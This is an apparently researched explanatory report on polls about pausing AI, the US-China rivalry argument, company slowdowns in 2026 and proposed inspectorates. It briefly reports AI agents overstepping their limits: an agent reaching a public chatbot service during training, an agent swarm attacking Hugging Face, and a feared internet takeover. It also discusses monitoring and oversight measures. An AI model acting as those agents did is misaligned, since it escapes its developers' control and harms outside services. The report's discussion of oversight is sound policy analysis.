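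The relationship between distrust and support for slowing AI may be different outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Where most people trust the regulator and are optimistic about AI, they may want both strong oversight and rapid development.

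## Support in six countries and the rivalry with China

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the London polling firm Public First offered the same choice to more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The news organisation Politico commissioned the survey. In every country, more people wanted to pause work on more powerful AI than to continue it, but support was lower than in polls that propose only a pause.

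American opponents of a pause often respond to such results by saying that China would take the lead if the United States stopped alone. Many Americans share this worry, but when pollsters ask them to weigh it against safety, more of them still choose limits on AI.

### Pausing or continuing

The Romanian news channel Digi24 paraphrases the two options in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Respondents could say that AI is good enough today and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of its significant benefits. The paraphrase includes no condition for ending the pause, so some respondents may have had a permanent stop in mind.

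Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax (2026). Digi24 writes that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but even in the United Kingdom the true share could be slightly below half. The evidence that more people support a pause than support continuing is stronger. The gap was at least 5.3 points in every country (45.1 minus 39.8), and with 2,000 respondents chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

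The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an article from a conservative American outlet, breaks down the answers of the 2,064 US respondents by their 2024 vote. The last row combines the respondents who saw a moderate risk, a significant risk or near certainty that AI will destroy humanity.

| Answer (%) | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 44 | 58 |
| Continue | 31 | 40 | 28 |
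| Don't know | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| At least a moderate risk | 63 | 61 | 72 |

Trump voters were close to evenly divided, favoring a pause by four points. That lead could easily be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about seven points if the sample included about 600 Trump voters. Adults who voted for neither candidate must have been much more likely to have no opinion than those who voted for one, since 22% of the whole sample had none.

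Among Americans, 63% saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity and 48% chose the pause, so at least 15% saw that risk but didn't choose the pause. Some may have doubted that a pause would work, or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

Public First did its fieldwork while current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have made people more worried than usual. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, described the results as a typical technology panic, with few harms today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expected the gap between people's fear of AI and their experience of it to close.

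American data give him little support. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Those under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, yet they were also more likely to favour a slower pace. However, RAND found that Americans who were more familiar with AI placed more value on US leadership. Experience with AI might therefore make people keener to compete without making them less afraid.

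### Why a second option lowers support

In Verasight's 2025 poll, which offered no rival policy, 67% of Americans favoured a pause and 16% opposed it. In Politico's poll, support was 19 points lower and opposition 15 points higher, probably in part because respondents had a positive reason to choose the other side. The polls also differ in date, sample and type of pause, so the question format does not explain the whole gap.

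When a pollster proposes only a pause, respondents have to think of its drawbacks themselves, and many won't in the few seconds they spend on the question. Politico's second option described the benefits they would give up by pausing. It also gave people who tend to agree with any statement a second statement to agree with.

Respondents also had to accept a reason along with each policy. Someone who fears today's AI companies and hopes for better cancer drugs might accept a pause but reject the claim that AI is already good enough. The "continue" option did not specify whether development would be regulated, so people who prefer guardrails to a ban, as most of AIPI's respondents did, could reasonably have chosen it.

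Offering a slowdown as a middle option would probably have reduced support for the pause further. The CBS News poll, taken right after Politico's, found that most Americans wanted AI slowed but very few wanted it stopped. Public First didn't offer that option, so respondents who wanted a slowdown had to choose between a halt and full continuation.

### The rivalry argument

President Trump has objected to slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The full argument has three premises:

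1. If the United States stops, China will keep building more powerful AI.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic or military power.
3. That power in China's hands would be worse for Americans than the dangers of a race.

If all three are true, stopping alone is worse than racing. Politicians rarely state the third premise, though the argument fails without it.

If the main danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, Americans would be at risk whoever built it, so winning the race would do little to protect them. But stopping American development would not protect them either if China went on to build the same system. Someone who fears loss of control therefore has a reason to favour the United States stopping alone only if American development adds to the danger. It might, because American companies may be the closest to building such a system, or because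 each country speeds up in response to the other.

Polls show how many people believe these premises, which is a separate matter from whether they are true.

#### Whether China would continue

In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), most Americans surveyed believed that somebody would develop superhuman AI, though some thought that technical limits or the government would prevent it.

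America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. The group's summary gives no date or sample size, but it mentions a 2022 White House document, so the poll is no older than that. The poll's question is close to the first premise but not the same, because China could slow down for its own reasons, such as fear of losing control, even if it would break a treaty.

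#### What a lead is worth

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June, 43% called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. If Americans thought that AI would give one country decisive power, most of them should have chosen one of the top two answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose them (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

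Responses here also depend heavily on the question asked. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 69% of 1,978 registered voters would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the race. TechNet represents technology companies, and it asked about a bad outcome without mentioning the downsides of avoiding it. In the AP-NORC survey of September 2026, respondents rated several goals for the government. Slightly under half considered competition with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

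The argument also assumes that the United States is ahead of China, which few Americans believe. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% considered them equal and 33% were not sure. A year earlier, a Gallup survey found that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). People who think China is ahead may want to catch up, or they may see little point in accepting extra danger for a race they expect to lose.

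#### A Chinese lead against a dangerous race

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 43% agreed with a statement very close to the third premise, that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Republicans were only somewhat more likely to agree than Democrats (47% to 37%). Among Generation Z, the youngest voters, 23% agreed. Together with Pew's figures, this suggests that the rivalry argument is much less persuasive to young Americans than to older ones.

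Other pollsters have made voters choose between caution and speed. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". This is weaker evidence against the rivalry argument than it appears, because the question did not mention that the United States might lose its lead by being careful. Respondents could choose caution and assume that the country would stay ahead anyway.

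Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a fairer test. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and less regulation, and told them that stricter rules could mean losing the lead to China. A majority chose stricter rules, though Swartz does not give its size. Even among Republicans, more people wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, so those who choose rules still care about the competition.

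Change Research asked about rules, though, and a country can regulate AI heavily and still build it. A halt would put the lead at much greater risk, so voters who accept stricter rules even if they might lose the lead might not accept a halt.

### Slower, and still faster than China

CBS News found that most Americans think the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China, yet most also want development to slow down. It also found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and that views did not closely follow age or party.

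People can want AI development to go slower than it does now and still want it to go faster than China's, because a country with a long lead could slow down and stay ahead. But in the Pew survey, three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. For those who think China is ahead, both wishes can be met only if China slows down too.

Many respondents probably didn't compare their answers like this. They may favor both caution and winning, in which case a politician can strengthen the wish to win by mentioning China, or the wish for caution by talking about loss of control. In a separate question about falling behind in Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not let other countries get ahead, even if staying in front meant taking risks. This is compatible with the 44% of Trump voters who chose a pause, because the two groups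 could be almost entirely different people.

### If China stopped too

Supporters of a pause can reply that the rivalry argument applies only to a country that stops alone. If the United States and China agreed to halt together, and each could check that the other had done so, neither would fall behind the other, and both would be safer from a system that nobody could control.

No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they would support a pause if China joined. The closest evidence comes from America's New Majority Project, which asked people about limits on AI before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI.

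| Preferred policy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66 | 50 |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19 | 33 |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Questions about a Chinese threat push people in one direction, so the fall may be larger than an ordinary political debate would cause. But some people stick with an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, which would make the fall smaller. The net loss of 16 points is a rough estimate of how many people support limits but hesitate when they think about China. A joint halt might win many of them back by removing their reason to hesitate. It could also attract people who wanted speed from the start only because of China.

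Distrust of China may be a smaller obstacle to a joint halt than the 74% suggests. That question was about trusting China to comply, while inspections are meant for parties that don't trust each other. A voter could expect China to cheat and still support an agreement, believing that inspectors would catch it. That reasoning depends on whether inspectors could find hidden development, which most voters have no way to judge. A halt would also keep the leading country ahead, so Americans who think China leads might consider it a bad deal even with perfect verification.

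US voters are almost evenly split on working with other countries on AI rules when the question doesn't mention a pause. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The question did not name China, and voters might be more willing to coordinate with Canada than with China. It also did not include a benefit in return, such as a Chinese promise to stop.

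### Countries with less to lose

The rivalry argument is weaker in countries that don't host the leading AI companies. Spain, for example, has no lead in AI to lose by agreeing to a pause. In Politico's poll, 53% of respondents in both Canada and the United Kingdom accepted other countries gaining a technological advantage in AI for the sake of safety.

American support for a pause, at 48%, is in the middle of the range for the six countries, which suggests that rivalry with China does not strongly discourage it. But Americans are also more hostile to AI than many Europeans, which may hide such an effect. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

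That difference may help explain why support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany. Opinion in Germany is also less settled. In the survey that Social Europe reports, 41–45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral answers or didn't know when asked about AI's merits.

In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, a 2025 study of seven EU countries, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each country thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI development. This was true even in Germany, France and Spain, where roughly half or fewer of respondents chose a pause in Politico's poll.

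Public attitudes in China and the United States matter most for a joint halt, and both differ from attitudes in many other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Most of the countries that favoured international regulation are not home to the companies it would have to restrain.

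The same study found that people who saw AI as riskier, or its effects on society as less predictable, cared more about safety and less about innovation. People who favoured solving global problems together, even at some cost to national sovereignty, were more likely to prefer international regulation. Fear of AI alone may therefore not create support for a joint halt, since some people who fear it would rather have strict national rules.

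### Comparing trust between political systems

Preferring national regulation is easier for people who trust their own government. In Li's parallel surveys, Americans and Chinese people both trusted their own government most to govern AI. But Americans may still not trust theirs very much. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use.

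Part of that doubt concerns the people in office. The president was a Republican, and most Democrats and independents shared the doubt, while Republicans were divided. A change of president would probably change many of these answers. In China, where one party governs permanently, a question about trust in the government is a question about the whole political system, and criticising it can be risky. Some Chinese respondents may therefore say they trust the government when they don't, especially if they suspect their answers aren't private.

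Researchers can estimate how common this is with a list experiment. They show half of the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many are true, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on any one statement. The other half sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "I trust the government to control AI". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, the difference implies that about 60% agree with the fifth statement. If 85% had agreed when asked directly, the direct question would have overstated trust by about 25 percentage points. The method needs large samples because it estimates a share from the difference between two averages.

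People judge governments against what they expect from them, so a citizen who expects little may report more trust than one who expects a lot and feels let down. High trust in a government to regulate AI, as Stanford HAI found in Southeast Asia, may also reflect optimism about AI more than confidence in regulators.

Trust is easier to compare across countries when a survey asks each person about several governments. In 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Someone who rates every government generously raises all four answers, so the gaps between the ratings are easier to compare across countries than the ratings themselves. This doesn't correct for fear, because someone who is afraid to criticise their own government can still criticise a foreign one freely.

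Comparisons between established democracies are therefore safer, provided that the questions match and readers allow for who is in power. Trust in companies is somewhat easier to compare, because criticising a company is usually less dangerous than criticising a government, although the difference is smaller where the state controls the companies. For Politico's poll, Public First asked whether AI company employees who warn that AI will kill everyone believe it or are marketing their products. In all six countries, people tended to think the warnings were sincere, though Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing. People can think an employee's warning is sincere without trusting the employer to act on it. In the CBS News survey of September 2026, Americans tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves.

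## Slowdowns led by the companies in 2026

Despite the public's low expectations of them, two leading AI companies slowed their work in 2026. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model. These decisions show that a company can stop quickly when its leaders want to. But none of the year's voluntary measures let outsiders order a halt or punish an early restart, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September did not change this.

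### An employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324 and names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

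The signatories asked only for the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the statement.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, links this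 second pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

OpenAI says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It did not stop selling AI. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new frontier models during the autumn, and that both said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

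### Amodei's plan

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. He said AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could move too fast for people to understand the results. He also feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

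Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good subjects for that research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His disagreement with the signatories of the 2023 letter is therefore partly about timing.

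His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warns that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. But *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time to pass.

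Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a finished model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

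The US and Chinese governments matter most for the third step, and neither welcomed the plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator would each check that this monitoring works. A board committee would receive both sets of reports and see that any problems were fixed.

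The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's. The signatories plan to meet to set standards. They also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

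None of these four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, so a company could follow the accord and still speed up. The accord's name is also misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the accord covers today's most capable models as well as superintelligence in the sense used here. If the new usage spreads, pollsters will have to define superintelligence even more carefully.

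### Two announcements on 30 November

Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and small-scale research continued during it.

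Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. A few weeks earlier, METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year that included six weeks without any progress would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

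Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, the company will not use that model in research to make the next generation more capable. This gives human researchers some time to study it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait more than four times as long, 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

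In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He rejects a general halt, but he wants authorities to be able to block the training of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. For the company concerned, that would be a pause in the sense used here, because it could resume once it met the standard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi wants him to say whether he would still reject a general halt if every relevant country took part.

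OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its model is doing.

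To define the limits, OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says that the company considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in fragments known as tokens, and if a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually occur in a passage, then:

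perplexity = *e*^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, *e*^−400. If the first divides the passage into 200 tokens and the second into 250, their perplexities are *e*^2 (about 7.4) and *e*^1.6 (about 5.0). The second seems better, although both predict the passage equally well.

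A shared method could correct for this, but other weaknesses are harder to fix. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a limit. Perplexity also has no obvious human equivalent for complex work, and someone would have to decide which score is too far beyond people. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from its internal code.

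### Who could stop a company

The measures differ in who would decide on a halt, who would check it and what would happen if a company broke its commitment. The last row includes Amodei's proposed law for comparison, because it is the only measure that a regulator would have the power to enforce.

| Measure | Who decides | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Governments, once the tools exist | Nobody yet | No commitment to break |
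| Training pauses and delays | The company | Mainly the company | It can restart early without penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, which lets them in | Evaluators such as METR | Evaluators can report it |
| White House Accord | Each company | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | The board should see that it is fixed |
| OpenAI's capability limits | "Society", by a route left open | Left open | Left open |
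| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and a regulator | Public agencies or testers they license | The regulator can block training or release |

Evaluators are the closest thing to a working outside check on the companies. METR, for example, published an estimate of Anthropic's speed that was awkward for a company that wants to be known for caution. But evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation. Thezvi argues that the companies have not given the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them.

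A company that causes harm can still be sued, and Amodei wants this to remain true even for companies that comply with a new AI law. But a company that broke a promise to pause would be liable only if somebody was hurt. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

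### Trust in companies to restrain themselves

Few likely voters trusted the companies on safety before they began to slow down. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, and found that only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Common Dreams reported the results in December 2025 in *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

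In the same poll, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Demand Progress was campaigning at the time against a Republican effort to stop states from regulating AI, and the agree/disagree format may have inflated these majorities. The low trust figures are harder to attribute to the sponsor, because the AIMS survey, run by a research group, also found that only a minority trusted AI companies to put safety first.

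The 2026 pauses might have reassured people that companies will stop when they see danger, or alarmed them by confirming that there was something to fear. The CBS News poll of 16–18 September, taken days after Amodei's first essay, still found little confidence that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. In AIPI's June survey, before the pauses, respondents preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%.

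### The case for relying on companies

Companies know their systems better than anyone else and can act at once. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and by 30 July Altman had said that it had forced a pause in training. Congress would have been very unlikely to write a bill in that time. The September problem arose inside a training task, so a regulator without access to OpenAI's computers would not have known about it until the company chose to report it.

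Amodei also says that companies copy each other's good behaviour. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, fits this account. It is weaker evidence that companies would copy a practice that slows them down. Altman could match a promise of access in a day, but matching a six-week training delay would lose OpenAI time against every competitor that refused to do the same.

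Amodei himself doesn't think this is enough. In his November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Why competition makes restraint fragile

Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In this invented example with two companies, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to company A and the second is its value to company B.

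| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

A penalty for racing changes the result if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 1. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, for example, the penalty has to be more than 2. The voluntary measures carry almost no penalty apart from damage to a company's reputation, so slowing would not be worthwhile even if evaluators caught every breach.

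But perhaps the companies are as afraid of an accident as their leaders say. Suppose that fear lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each company then prefers to slow down as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In that case, evaluators could be enough without any penalty, because each company only needs to know that its rival has slowed.

OpenAI's case for common standards makes most sense in this second situation. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control over the future, and it wants standards that keep caution from putting it at a disadvantage. But every leading company would have to share that preference. Musk's remark that research is unlikely to slow is a reason to doubt that they all do, and American evaluators have no access to Chinese laboratories.

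Investors may also push a company back towards racing. Before Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so a short delay evidently need not frighten shareholders. But they may have been reacting to his statement in the same essay that Anthropic was using its own AI to replace outside software. Shares in several software companies fell that day.

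### Warnings from people with something to sell

Some people suspect a sales pitch when executives warn that their own products are dangerous. Alberto notes that some read Amodei's September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", the share sale that Anthropic was then preparing. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that favor it over its competitors. Regulatory capture is a plausible motive for some of his proposals, since a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, but it explains less well why he would ask for a regulator with the power to stop Anthropic's own training.

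There is only indirect evidence on whether such warnings raise public support for a pause. The 2023 pause polls found somewhat more support when the question mentioned over 1,000 technology leaders than when it mentioned only "some", but the polls also differed in other ways. In Verasight's experiment, putting Senator Sanders' name on a proposal made little difference, but he is not an AI expert.

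The people in Politico's poll who thought AI employees' warnings were sincere may judge chief executives differently. An employee who resigns to give a warning loses a salary, while an executive who gives the same warning before a share sale may gain from the attention. The public can also take executives' warnings seriously without trusting their companies any more than before, in which case the warnings would mainly increase demand for someone else to control a slowdown.

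## Putting advanced AI under one national or international body

People who believe AI companies' warnings but distrust the companies need someone else to control the technology. One option is to put the most capable AI under a single body. That body could be a national project that builds the AI for one country, a joint laboratory that builds it for the countries that own the lab, or an inspectorate that builds nothing and stops everyone from exceeding a limit.

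Distrust is a bigger problem for the two builders than for the inspectorate, because a builder could use superintelligence against other people, while the inspectorate could only prevent it from being built. The inspectorate is less dangerous only if the governments behind it apply the limit to themselves.

### Who would build, use and stop advanced AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which could include superintelligence. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

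The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because the US Army ran that project and owned what it produced. The commission instead suggested giving long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which leaves it unclear who would control the finished system.

"CERN for AI" is an even looser label. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a laboratory that would study how to make AI reliable and also scale promising approaches into "cutting-edge systems" (CFG's *Building CERN for AI*). The laboratory would have its own research teams and fund outside groups. An earlier version for the European Union, by Pataki, Reddel and Juijn, would share the benefits among participating governments and businesses and let like-minded countries outside the EU join.

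Other versions have different members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford, is addressed to "bridge powers", countries that risk becoming dependent on the United States or China. Brundage sketches his own version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He slightly prefers the CERN label to "Manhattan Project for AI", which he notes could also mean various things.

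The model for the inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed a similar agency for AI in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

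| | National project | Joint laboratory | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | One government and its contractors | Staff and partners of the member states | Nobody, above a limit |
| Who may use the systems | Whoever that government allows | Members, and perhaps their businesses | Anyone, but only systems below the limit or already built |
| Who can stop the work | The same government | The members, by a voting rule they agree | Inspectors, backed by the member states |

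A joint laboratory may be hard to set up. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argues that CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and that particle physics differs from AI research, so copying CERN for AI is unlikely to work. He thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly assesses other people's research, is more feasible. Such a panel could tell governments how dangerous a system is but would have no power to stop it. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists what a CERN-like body would need, including its own computing, secure funding and working relations with companies and states.

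*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a well-funded CERN-style laboratory would not slow other developers. It predicts that without a pause, the laboratory would trail the companies by two or three generations of models. The essay argues for an IAEA-style enforcer instead, because a research centre without enforcement powers does not change companies' incentives.

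### How inspectors could find a forbidden training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty for an international enforcer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's AI.

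The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as FLOP. States would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token of text. A model with 50 billion parameters would therefore reach the ban after about 3.3 trillion tokens:

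6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24

The limit is low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation as the limit allows, so nobody could lawfully train either model again. The researchers chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and the coalition could change it later.

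Inspectors would look for chips because they can't see a training run directly. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

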